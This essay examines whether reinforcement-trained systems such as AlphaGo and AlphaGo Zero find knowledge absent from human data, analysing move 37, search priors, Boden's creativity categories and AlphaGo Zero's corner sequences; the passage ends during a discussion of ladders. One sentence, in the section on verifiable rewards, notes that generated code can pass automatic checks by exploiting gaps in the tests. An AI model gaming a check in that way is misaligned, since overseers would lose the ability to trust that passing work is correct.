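# Evidence that reinforcement-trained systems discover knowledge absent from human data

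## What it means for a machine to know something humans do not

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, a rule scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to good results more likely. Imitation learning, the main alternative, trains a system to predict or copy what people did or wrote. A system that learns from reward does not have to agree with any human, so it might find things that no human has found. Researchers have claimed such discoveries for programs that play Go and chess, programs that search for algorithms, and language models that do mathematics.

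Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitation alone probably cannot reach superhuman ability in many important fields, because human data cannot include theorems or scientific breakthroughs that people have not yet discovered. They also think that when the field turned from game-playing programs to language models, it lost "an agent's ability to self-discover its own knowledge". Both men have spent their careers on reinforcement learning, and the essay is partly a manifesto for it.

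### Copying games and winning them

Suppose two programs learn chess. The first gets a large file of recorded games. For each position, it guesses the next move, then adjusts itself to make the move the human played more likely. The second gets only the rules. It plays games, receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and adjusts itself to make moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. If the players in the file habitually overlook a winning sacrifice, the first program learns to overlook it too, and doing so improves its training score. If the second program tries the sacrifice and wins, it becomes more likely to play it again.

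Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, used both methods on one network design. Their program was AlphaGo, which the company DeepMind built to play the board game Go. In the copying stage, each update changed the network's weights in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \log p(a \mid s)}{\partial \sigma}$$

where $s$ is a board position, $a$ is the move a human expert made there, $p$ is the probability the network gave that move, and $\sigma$ stands for the weights. In the reward stage the update was

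$$\frac{\partial \log p(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

where $\rho$ stands for the weights, $a_t$ is now the program's own move at turn $t$, and $z_t$ is +1 if the program went on to win and −1 if it lost. The two formulas are nearly the same. In the second, though, no human move appears anywhere, and the result of the game decides whether a move gains or loses probability. The copying network picked the expert's move in 57.0% of positions it had not seen before. The researchers then started the reward stage from those copied weights, and the resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the copy.

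In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) took the network design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, and trained it on human games from the website Lichess. They trained it to predict the move a human would play rather than to find the best move. They made nine versions, each for a different band of playing strength, and each version was most accurate at predicting the moves of players near its own band.

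How firmly does copying tie a system to its demonstrators? Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a limit for an idealised case. Take $k$ players, each of whom chooses moves with certain probabilities, and a learner with unlimited data that reproduces the mixture of their play exactly. Its expected score is then the average of the players' scores, and an average cannot exceed its largest member:

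$$R(\text{copy}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{player}_i) \le \max_i R(\text{player}_i)$$

A model trained only to imitate people can play better than any of them. If three players each find the best move in a position 60% of the time and otherwise make different mistakes, a model that reproduces their mix of moves also finds it 60% of the time. A model that always plays the move it rates likeliest finds it every time, because the best move is more common in the data than any single mistake. Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess models trained only on games by players below a set rating. The models limited to players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500 when they nearly always chose the likeliest move. The model limited to 1500 showed no such gain, which the researchers attribute to a lack of diversity in its data. A rating of 1500 is roughly that of an average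 Lichess player, so the models that surpassed their players were still far from superhuman.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this first route "skill denoising" and adds two more: skill selection, where the model draws on whichever source is good at the task, and skill generalization, where it applies what it learned to questions that none of its sources could answer. The last route means that imitation does not always limit a model to what its sources know. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues are therefore right to write only that expert data "may impose a ceiling" in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, their paper on AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero. The ceiling does apply to majority voting, which can only pick a move that a good share of the players already favour.

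Silver and Sutton point out that when people reward a system's actions according to their own opinions, the system cannot discover strategies that those people undervalue. To discover such strategies, it needs rewards based on what its actions lead to. Even these rewards don't guarantee discovery, because training can only strengthen moves that the program has tried.

### The working parts

Three terms recur in all the cases. The *policy* is the part of a system that assigns a probability to each possible next action, such as a move or a word. A *value network* is a neural network that estimates how likely a position is to lead to a win. In *self-play*, a system plays against versions of itself and learns from who won. AlphaGo played against randomly chosen earlier versions of its policy so that it would not adapt to a single opponent.

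*Tree search* means looking ahead through possible continuations before acting. A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can examine every continuation. Monte Carlo tree search, the version used in these systems, runs many simulated continuations and concentrates them on moves that have turned out well so far and moves to which the policy gives a high probability. The extra weight for a high probability shrinks as the search visits a move more often, which shifts the search towards moves it has visited less. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move it had visited most.

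For a language model, the "move" is the next word or piece of a word. A *base model* is a language model that has learned to predict text but has had no reinforcement learning yet, so it is an imitation learner on a very large scale. Developers can then train it further with a *verifiable reward*, which is a reward determined by an automatic check. In *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the reward is 1 if the model's final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it does not. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a computer can also check whether code passes its tests, whether a formal proof holds, and who won a game. Go and theorem proving are therefore both suited to this kind of training. DeepMind's AlphaProof began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and, by Silver and Sutton's account, then generated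 a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. The *Guide* also notes that output can pass the check without being right, as when code exploits gaps in the tests.

### Surprise and knowledge

On 3 May 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played the first game of a rematch against IBM's computer Deep Blue. He won, but the machine's 44th move puzzled him, and according to *Man vs Machine*, a page on his website, he attributed it to "superior intelligence". *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, an article in The Conversation, reports that one of the designers later said a glitch had stopped the program from choosing any of the moves it had analysed, so it played one at random. If the designer was right, Kasparov mistook a random move for a sign of intelligence. Kasparov's page calls the bug alleged, however, and accounts differ on how much the episode unsettled him.

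Surprise is weak evidence of knowledge because it depends on what the observer expected, and a bug can produce it as easily as an insight can. A surprising output counts as knowledge only if it is correct and also useful in other situations. The second condition excludes lucky guesses.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, define knowledge as information that someone can use to solve a task, and a concept as a unit of knowledge with everything irrelevant removed. For example, a person who has grasped the concept of a beak can use it to pick out birds. The researchers test for a concept by passing it to another agent, first a second AI system and then human grandmasters, and seeing whether it helps. This minimal definition doesn't require the machine to believe or understand anything, so we can ask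 whether AlphaZero found something without first settling whether it has beliefs. They name move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as a prominent example of knowledge that only machines have. A single strong move can show that an idea was correct, but it takes more positions to show that the idea is useful elsewhere.

### Three strengths of novelty

"New" covers at least three different claims, and they need different evidence.

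An idea is *new to the system* if it was absent from the system's training data. Boden (2004) gives a human example in *Creativity in a Nutshell*. She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The comparison is new to the girl, even though Shakespeare made it first.

An idea is *new to humans* if it is absent from the human record. The first person to put wheels on a suitcase had an idea that was new in this sense, even though wheels and suitcases were already familiar.

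An idea is *new in its parts* if nobody could have assembled it from known pieces. Everyday examples are scarce, but one may be the discovery by the first baker who left dough standing too long that it rose, since no cook at the time knew of leavening.

Boden distinguishes psychological creativity, which produces ideas new to the person who has them, from historical creativity, or H-creativity, which produces ideas that *so far as we know* no one else has had. A claim that an idea is new to humans is therefore always a claim that a search of the record found no earlier example. Novelty to the system is easy to show for a program that starts from random play, since even a centuries-old opening is new to it, but much harder to show for a language model trained on a large part of the public internet.

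Whether a discovery has new parts depends on how small the parts are. Every game of Go consists of legal moves and every proof consists of familiar symbols, so any discovery is a recombination of known parts if the parts are small enough. The claim that a discovery has new parts is therefore meaningful only relative to a stated list of known ones, such as known openings or published lemmas.

### Where superhuman performance comes from

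A machine can also outperform people without knowing anything new. In the preprint of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) distinguish three possible sources of superhuman performance: computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that humans do not possess. A pocket calculator has only computing power. Early chess engines also depended largely on it. Schut and colleagues describe them as relying on human knowledge and winning because they could examine vastly more variations than a person. A program that connected two published findings no reader had put together would be an example of the second source, new reasoning over existing knowledge.

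Tree search makes it hard to tell whether a brilliant move came from learned knowledge or from looking further ahead. One check is to turn the search off, as Silver, Huang and colleagues did with AlphaGo's reward-trained policy. It still won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Go program that ran 100,000 simulations for each move. Much of its strength therefore came from what the network had learned rather than from lookahead during the game.

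Schut and colleagues call both the new reasoning and the missing knowledge "superhuman knowledge". That suits their purpose, which is to teach people whatever the machine has and they lack. But the term doesn't distinguish new combinations of existing human knowledge from knowledge humans never had, which is the distinction a sceptic cares about most.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Boden made a similar distinction about human minds well before these systems existed. She defined creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable, and described three ways to arrive at them.

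Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity. *Combinational* creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as in a cartoon that drew Ken Livingstone, then Mayor of London and a known lover of newts, as a newt. *Exploratory* creativity finds new ideas within an accepted style of thinking, which she calls a conceptual space, much as a driver might turn onto a lane that was on his map but that he had never noticed. *Transformational* creativity changes the conceptual space itself. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, gives the example of the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring structure for benzene. Kekulé dropped that assumption and opened up a whole branch of chemistry. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) turns Boden's scheme into search operations for language models, which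 change the source of the ideas, the solution within the rules, or the rules themselves.

Wiggins objected that transformation is only exploration at a higher level, a search through possible sets of rules. Boden replies that exploring leaves the initial rules of the space unchanged, while transforming alters some of them. She concedes that the boundary is not sharp, since even a trivial rule change allows things that were impossible before, and somebody has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental.

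In board games, whether a program has explored a space or altered it depends on how the space is defined. If the rules of Go define it, a program can only explore it, because every move it makes is legal. But if the space is Go as professionals understood it, including their sense of which moves are worth considering, a program alters the space when it wins by breaking one of their principles. Boden's wording favours the second reading, since she describes conceptual spaces as styles of thought shared by a social group.

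Combination is not trivial either. In 2009 Boden thought it the hardest of the three for a computer, because picking the apt combinations out of the endless pointless ones takes rich knowledge of the world. Language models now have such knowledge, but they are still uneven at combining ideas. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) reports a test of 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on random pairs such as a blue whale and a mattress. The models were on average 10 to 16 percentage points better at finding associations and analogies than at blending the two things into one coherent idea.

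*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) argues that Boden's whole scheme is outdated because AI produces so many ideas that genuine transformation becomes hard to distinguish from "sophisticated combinational mimicry at scale." It also argues that her vocabulary lets academics keep treating AI as a mere tool. The first complaint is fair, but it mainly concerns what happened inside the machine. A mathematician can still ask whether a finished proof uses known methods or a new one.

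Boden wrote in 2004 that getting a program to transform its own rules is relatively simple. The difficulty is stating what is valuable clearly enough for the program to judge the results. A gallery visitor had to choose among computer-evolved pictures, but in "more well-regulated domains" the program could apply the criterion itself. Her early example was a program for locating leaks in oil pipelines. Go, chess and formal mathematics are also such domains, because a computer can establish who won or whether a proof holds.

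## AlphaGo's move 37

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016, AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 world titles. Move 37, which people still cite, came in the second game, on 10 March, when AlphaGo played black.

### A stone one line too high

Go players count lines from the edge of the board. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) repeats a saying among players that the fourth line brings influence, the third brings territory, and the second brings only defeat. Influence is the effect stones have on the area around them. Co-author Fan Hui was the European champion when AlphaGo beat him 5–0 in October 2015.

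A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side facing the centre, so that it presses that stone towards the edge. The target is usually on the third line. The defender pushes along that line and gains territory, while the attacker builds a wall on the fourth line that faces the centre. AlphaGo's 37th move, at P10, was a shoulder hit on the fifth line against a white stone on the fourth. This let White push along the fourth line and enclose a deeper strip of territory. By the reasoning of the saying, Black was giving White a large and certain gain in exchange for a vague advantage in the centre.

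According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, Lee played P11 instead of taking the deeper strip at once with the push at Q10, because he felt he had to defend the upper part of the board. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, connected the shoulder hit to earlier moves that had also looked wrong. At move 13 AlphaGo had played elsewhere when professionals would have extended along the bottom. At move 15 it had threatened to cut two white stones apart, which players normally leave until much later. Kierulf thought moves 29 and 37 made the whole sequence work, and counted about ten points of black territory there by the end.

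Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank, 9 dan, was commentating in English. He had thought AlphaGo's openings against Fan Hui too orthodox and had found nothing original in game one. Move 37 "really took me by surprise", he told the American Go E-Journal, and he was fairly sure it had surprised Lee too. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *what was so great about move 37* recalls Redmond automatically moving the stone to where he "knew" it should be. In emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a player called Shenoute passed on a rumour that the Chinese champion Gu Li and other professionals had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves, and asked whether it was move 37.

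*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable* (Bailey, 2017) reports that Lee spent 15 minutes on his reply. Lee resigned after 211 moves. The American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) records him saying afterwards, "I am speechless," and adding that he had never felt ahead. Lee had thought AlphaGo was a machine that merely calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he said, as quoted on Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page.

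### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Where the move came from depends on which parts of the program learned from people and which learned from winning. Silver and colleagues built AlphaGo in four stages.

1. They trained a policy network to predict human moves, using 160,000 games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan on the KGS Go Server, a website for playing Go. They also trained a much cruder "rollout policy" on human games. It matches the human's choice only 24.2% of the time, but it needs 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds, so it can play a game to the end very quickly.
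2. They copied the policy network and improved the copy through self-play. This took one day and 10,000 batches of 128 games.
3. They generated more than 30 million further games, took one position from each, and trained the value network to predict who went on to win.
4. For matches, they combined these parts in a Monte Carlo tree search.

The third stage matters for move 37 because it trained the value network on millions of positions that no sensible player would have reached. The human-trained policy played the opening of each game up to a randomly chosen turn. Then the program made one legal move completely at random, and the self-play policy finished the game. The value network learned from the position just after the random move. The board has 361 points, so the random move must have landed on each of them tens of thousands of times, though it was seldom a good move.

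The researchers used only one position from each self-play game because consecutive positions are nearly identical and share the same result. A value network trained on complete human games memorised the results, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. The network trained on self-play positions had an error of 0.226 on its training data and 0.234 on new positions.

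In a match, each simulation follows the tree of possible moves down to a position that the search has not yet evaluated. AlphaGo rates that position in two ways. The value network gives an estimate $v$, and the rollout policy plays the game out to a result $z$ of +1 or −1. The rating is a weighted average of the two:

$$V = (1-\lambda)\,v + \lambda z$$

Silver and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so the two count equally. The program then updates the average rating of every move along the path.

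AlphaGo's search took its prior probabilities, which determine the moves it explores first, from the human-trained policy. The self-play policy was the stronger player, but the program as a whole did better with the human-trained one. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The self-play policy therefore did not directly affect which moves AlphaGo considered during a match. Reinforcement learning affected those choices through the value network, which worked better when based on the self-play policy than on the human-trained one.

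The researchers also removed parts of the program and measured the drop in its Elo rating. A gap of 230 points means the stronger side wins about 79% of games. The full program on a single machine rated 2890. Without the value network it fell to 2416, still far above the best commercial program, Crazy Stone, at 1929. When they kept the value network but replaced the human-trained policy network with a simple pattern-matching policy, it fell to 2077. By this measure, AlphaGo depended more on its model of human play than on the value network, which came from reinforcement learning.

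All these figures describe the version that played Fan Hui in October 2015. DeepMind kept working on AlphaGo before the match with Lee, so applying the figures to move 37 assumes that the later version divided the work the same way.

### What "one in ten thousand" measures

After the match, Google wrote that, "based on our data", move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. That number must have come from a model rather than a count of games, since by the 37th move a game has almost certainly reached a position that has never occurred before. AlphaGo included a policy network trained on human games to estimate how likely a human was to play each move, and Google was probably reporting that this network gave move 37, at P10, a probability of about 0.0001.

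With 36 stones already played, about 325 points were empty, so the network's probability for P10 was about thirty times lower than the 1 in 325 chance of picking it at random. Most legal moves in any Go position are pointless, and a good model of human play will give many of them tiny probabilities too. The figure shows that the move was unlike the moves the network was trained to predict, but not whether it was good.

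The 1-in-10,000 estimate also depends on whose games the network learned from. The training games came from strong players on one website, and more than a third were handicap games, in which the weaker side starts with extra stones. A model of top professionals might have given a different number. We also don't know how accurate the network was for such rare moves. It predicted the human's choice 57% of the time, but that doesn't show that moves it rated at 0.0001 are actually played once in 10,000 positions. Checking that would take a very large number of such predictions.

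The figure often appears in a shorter form. Google DeepMind's page gives the move "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used", which could suggest that AlphaGo itself was unlikely to play it. But AlphaGo's chance of playing the move depended on its search, whose results can differ greatly from the priors it starts with.

### How the search can overrule its prior

At each step of a simulation, AlphaGo follows the move $a$ with the highest score:

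$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average rating of the positions the search has reached through move $a$, $P(a)$ is the move's prior probability, $N(a)$ is the number of visits to it, and $N$ is the number of visits to all moves from the same position. The constant $c$, which Silver and colleagues set to 5, controls how much the search explores. The second term is the bonus for moves with a high prior.

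In a hypothetical position, only two moves are worth considering. An ordinary move has a prior of 0.5 and a steady rating of 0.10, slightly better than even. A shoulder hit has a prior of 0.0001 and would earn a rating of 0.20, but the search hasn't explored it yet. In this example, an unvisited move starts with a rating of 0.

| Simulations so far | Score of ordinary move | Score of shoulder hit |
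|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.125 | 0 + 0.050 = 0.050 |
| 40,000 | 0.10 + 0.013 = 0.113 | 0 + 0.100 = 0.100 |
| about 49,500 | 0.10 + 0.011 = 0.111 | 0 + 0.111 = 0.111 |
| one visit later | 0.10 + 0.011 = 0.111 | 0.20 + 0.056 = 0.256 |
| 99,000 | 0.10 + 0.016 = 0.116 | 0.20 + 0.000 = 0.200 |

For the first 49,500 simulations, the search visits only the ordinary move. Meanwhile, the shoulder hit's bonus grows with the square root of total visits, until its score exceeds the ordinary move's and the search tries it once. That simulation rates the shoulder hit at 0.20, and every later simulation goes to it. The two moves have equal visits by 99,000 simulations. If the search stops at 150,000, the shoulder hit has about 100,500 visits and the ordinary move has 49,500, so AlphaGo plays the shoulder hit.

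If the first rating had been 0.05, the shoulder hit would have scored only 0.106 and the search would have gone straight back to the ordinary move. A low prior delays the first time the search tries a move, and the ratings then determine whether it keeps exploring that move. The search also needs enough time, since one that stopped at 40,000 simulations would never have tried the shoulder hit. AlphaGo had plenty of time because each processor thread could run about 1,000 rollouts a second, and the version that played the formal games against Fan Hui used 1,202 processors.

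Bailey applied similar reasoning to the real game. Move 37 needed a very high rating to overcome its low prior. Because the rollout policy had learned from human games, Bailey concluded that the high rating must have come from the value network and therefore from self-play. This is plausible but not certain. The rollout policy only had to play on from positions where move 37 had already been played, and human-like play from there could also have favoured Black. Searching many moves deep could have raised the rating too, whether the estimates came from the value network or the rollouts.

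Silver and colleagues published the value network's ratings, the rollouts' ratings, the priors and the share of visits for one position from an informal game against Fan Hui. The same breakdown for move 37, taken from the program's records, would show which part of the program favoured it.

### Was it a good move, and was it new?

AlphaGo won the game, but the win is weak evidence about the quality of one move out of 211. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* states that move 37 did not win the game, citing expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. Lee, however, felt that he never led, and AlphaGo's evaluation reportedly showed it steadily ahead in the last part of the game. The article asks who besides AlphaGo one could consult about the disagreement.

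AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports an analysis of the move by KataGo, a strong open-source Go program that DeepMind did not build. KataGo would have played the same shoulder hit, but only after one other exchange (a move and its reply). This is the best evidence that the move was sound, because neither AlphaGo's reputation nor the drama of the match could influence KataGo's analysis. However, both programs learned through self-play and use tree search, so they could share a blind spot.

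It is harder to establish whether anyone had played such a move before. Shoulder hits are common, but AlphaGo's was unusually far from the edge of the board. On the day of the game, the forum user RobertJasiek pointed to Takemiya Masaki, a former world champion known for building in the centre. Takemiya had played on the sixth line to reduce an opponent's area, conceding territory on the fourth, and RobertJasiek expected him to approve of move 37. In *A further AlphaGo/Go Seigen parallel*, the Go historian John Fairbairn (2017) presents a professional game from 1935 in which Black's 51st move was "an unusual shoulder hit", in what he calls true AlphaGo style. The game was played during Shin Fuseki, a Japanese movement that put new emphasis on the centre. Neither example is the same move in the same situation, but both show professionals accepting a similar trade-off decades earlier.

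Professionals' surprise at a move is weak evidence that it is absent from human games. *alphago self-analysis by fan hui* describes another AlphaGo move, an attachment to a corner formation. The champion Chang Hao had learned as a student that it suited only handicap games or awkward situations. But a database of professional games contained more than 1,000 examples of the move, which Hashimoto Utaro had introduced in the 1930s.

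Counting earlier games can give firmer evidence of novelty. In the post about the 1935 game, Fairbairn also discusses an opening position that had appeared in 354 professional games before AlphaGo. A later version of the program chose a sixth move there that no professional had ever played. Move 37 is harder to test this way because the full position was unique, so someone has to decide which features make another move "the same". The idea is very old if any shoulder hit counts, and new if only a fifth-line hit with this arrangement of stones counts, though by that standard almost every move in the middle of a game is new.

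### Lee's move 78

Three days later, having lost the first three games, Lee won the fourth. Playing white, he placed a stone between two enemy stones, a move called a wedge, at move 78. AlphaGo made a mistake on its next move, and Lee won by resignation after 180 moves. Google gave the wedge the same 1 in 10,000 chance as move 37. Because a human played the wedge, that rating from the model cannot be treated as a boundary of human thought.

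The wedge may also have received too much praise. Redmond called it "really brilliant" on the day, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that by the next day Redmond had carefully reviewed the game and was convinced the move "didn't actually work", although it had somehow provoked a fatal error. DeepMind's team was still trying to understand that error.

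apetresc (2016), in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, opened a forum discussion of the move on the day of the game. One reply reported that two commentators, Kim Myungwan and Haylee, could not make the wedge work against correct answers, and that Gu Li had called it something like divine. Opinion did not settle quickly. Later in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a poster had heard that Gu Li and Ke Jie, another leading Chinese professional, had both found variations that favoured Lee. The user Kirby took a more relaxed view: players win at Go through their opponents' mistakes, even against a program this strong.

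The selection rule may partly explain AlphaGo's trouble. The search applied human-trained priors to the opponent's replies as well as to AlphaGo's own moves. A reply with a prior of 0.0001 would have received few visits, so AlphaGo may have prepared little for the wedge. This doesn't explain the bad answer at move 79, because by then the wedge was on the board and the search could start from that position.

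Move 37 became famous because it was improbable, it astonished experts, and the player who made it won. All of this was also true of move 78, but Redmond later concluded that a correct answer would have refuted it. There is better evidence that move 37 was sound, because another engine chose the same point.

### How much one move can prove

If KataGo's choice is right, AlphaGo found a strong move that its own model of human play considered very unlikely. One such case is enough to refute the idea that a program trained on human games can only play moves that those games make likely. It also shows concretely how a search guided by estimates of who will win can override a prior learned from human games.

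The case is weaker as evidence of new knowledge. AlphaGo may have learned to estimate accurately how much the centre is worth in general, or it may have found by calculation that P10 happened to work on this board. Distinguishing the two would require collecting many positions in which Go teaching undervalues a high shoulder hit and checking whether the value network rates the move highly before any search begins.

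The move may not have been new to the system. AlphaGo was trained on 160,000 human games, and a low probability means that moves of this kind were rare in comparable positions, though some may have occurred.

Experimental evidence of reinforcement learning's contribution to move 37 is missing. Bailey points out that two copies of AlphaGo trained from scratch would not necessarily both play the move, because training involves chance at several points. Researchers could train ten copies and test each on the position. They could also swap in a value network based on the human-trained policy, like the one Silver and colleagues built for their comparison. If AlphaGo no longer played the shoulder hit after the swap, the move would be attributable to self-play. If it still played the move even with rollouts alone, the move would be mostly attributable to search guided by human habits. No experiment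 on this version of AlphaGo could remove human games from its training history, but DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without any.

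## AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games, and what professionals learned from it

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, started from random weights and learned without the human games that may have contributed to AlphaGo's move 37. Researchers can also study more than a single move, because a program that plays millions of games develops recurring patterns of play, and its makers can record when each pattern appeared and whether it lasted.

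Removing the human games does not settle what was new to humans. Someone still has to compare the program's habits with the human record.

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they supplied. The program had the rules, including a scoring method, and its network matched the grid shape of the board. It could also use the fact that the rules work the same way when a position is rotated or reflected. It could consider every legal move, even those that fill in a player's own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. All earlier programs had ruled those moves out.

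### How search trains the network

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network where AlphaGo had two. For any position it gives a probability for every move, written $p$, and an estimate $v$ of who will win, from −1 to +1. Training repeats a loop:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of tree search, guided by the current network. The share of visits each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, $\pi$, and the program chooses its move from these.
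2. When the game ends, the rules determine the result $z$, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
3. The network's weights change so that $p$ moves closer to $\pi$ and $v$ moves closer to $z$.

Because the search has looked ahead, $\pi$ usually favours much stronger moves than $p$ does. The network therefore learns to produce at once an answer that previously took 1,600 simulations. The next search starts from this better guess and goes further. The quantity that training minimises is

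$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, and the second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those from the search. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

Suppose a position has only two moves. The network gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, but the search gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The second term of the loss is about 1.19. If training shifts the network's probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7, the term falls to about 0.95. If the network rated the position at 0.1, slightly favourable, and the player then lost, the first term adds $(-1 - 0.1)^2 = 1.21$. The calculation uses no human moves. At the start, when the network's guesses are worthless, the only reliable information is who won each finished game.

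A low prior could have hidden good moves from this process. In the earlier worked example, AlphaGo's search needed almost 50,000 simulations before it tried a move with a prior of 0.0001, and AlphaGo Zero had 1,600. Silver and colleagues dealt with this by mixing random noise into the priors at the start of each search:

$$P(a) = 0.75\,p_a + 0.25\,\eta_a$$

The noise $\eta$ falls mostly on a few moves, which differ in each search. If a move with a prior of 0.0001 gets a noise value of 0.2, its prior for that search rises to about 0.05, and the program will probably try it. If the move turns out badly, the search drops it. During the first 30 moves of each game, the program also picked moves in proportion to how often the search had visited them, instead of always taking the most-visited one, which led to more varied positions.

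Each new version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far. It took over generating the training games only if it won more than 55% of them, a result that two equal players would rarely produce by chance.

### The same network trained on human games

The first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol and had taken several months to train. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0, under the time limits used in the Lee Sedol match in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 of Google's specialised processors, and AlphaGo Lee ran on 48.

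AlphaGo Zero also had a better network than AlphaGo Lee, so the score does not show that human games had held AlphaGo Lee back. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of the network separately by training four designs on the same set of self-play games. Using a residual network, a more modern type, added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

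The better comparison in "Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" is between two networks of the same design, AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network and one trained to predict the moves of strong human players on the KGS server. The human-trained network predicted the human's move in 60.4% of test positions, more than any earlier program. It played better than the self-taught network at first, and it remained better at predicting both the moves and the winners of professional games. But the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

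Silver and colleagues think this suggests that AlphaGo Zero was learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". It may have been, but a program that played in a human style with fewer mistakes would also match human moves less often, so prediction accuracy cannot distinguish the two explanations.

The control also differs from AlphaGo Zero in more than the source of its data. It learned from a fixed collection of games, and only from the single move a person chose in each position. AlphaGo Zero learned from a search over many moves, across millions of its own games, which got better as it did. The experiment therefore shows that the whole loop of search and self-play beats copying these human games, but not how much a network could learn from a few million games by much stronger humans, which don't exist.

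AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept some hand-designed inputs. It beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. DeepMind then trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, on 29 million games, and it beat Master 89–11. Human games clearly did not prevent Master from becoming superhuman. It is uncertain whether they made it weaker, since the two programs also differed in other ways.

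### Corner sequences, old and new

A joseki is a standard sequence of corner moves that generations of players have judged fair to both sides. Joseki are good for testing whether a system rediscovers human knowledge because they are short and extensively documented, and a computer can count them. Silver and colleagues tracked which joseki AlphaGo Zero played as it trained.

| Hours of training | What AlphaGo Zero was doing |
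|---|---|
| 3 | Grabbing stones greedily, like a human beginner |
| 10 | Preferring a weak corner move |
| 19 | Showing the basics of keeping groups alive, influence and territory |
| 47 | Playing the 3-3 invasion, a joseki common among professionals, more than any other corner sequence |
| 70 | Playing balanced games with several battles at once |

Five well-known human joseki appeared during training. A sequence's first appearance is weak evidence that the program learned it, since a program that plays millions of games will play many short sequences by chance. Frequencies are better evidence because they show which sequences the program kept choosing. After 47 hours it favoured a sequence that professionals also played, and it later dropped that sequence for a variation that Silver and colleagues describe as previously unknown.

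AlphaGo Zero rediscovered human joseki (standard corner sequences) and played them often, then shifted to other variations as its results kept improving. Its departures from human play are more credible because it had already found the standard sequences.

Silver and Hassabis (2017) go further in DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, writing that the program "discovered new knowledge", including unconventional strategies. The joseki support this claim if "new" means new to humans, provided that nobody finds an earlier example. They are weaker evidence that the parts of the sequences were new, since the new variation began from an invasion that people already played.

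People learn ladders in their first Go lessons, but AlphaGo Zero, surprisingly, learned them only much later in its training. A ladder is a chase in which one player threatens to capture a stone, the other extends it, and the threat repeats in a zigzag that can cross the whole board. The fleeing stones escape if they reach a friendly stone, and otherwise they are captured at the edge. A human can follow the repeating pattern, but a network that hasn't learned it has to relate a fight in one corner to a single stone in the opposite one.

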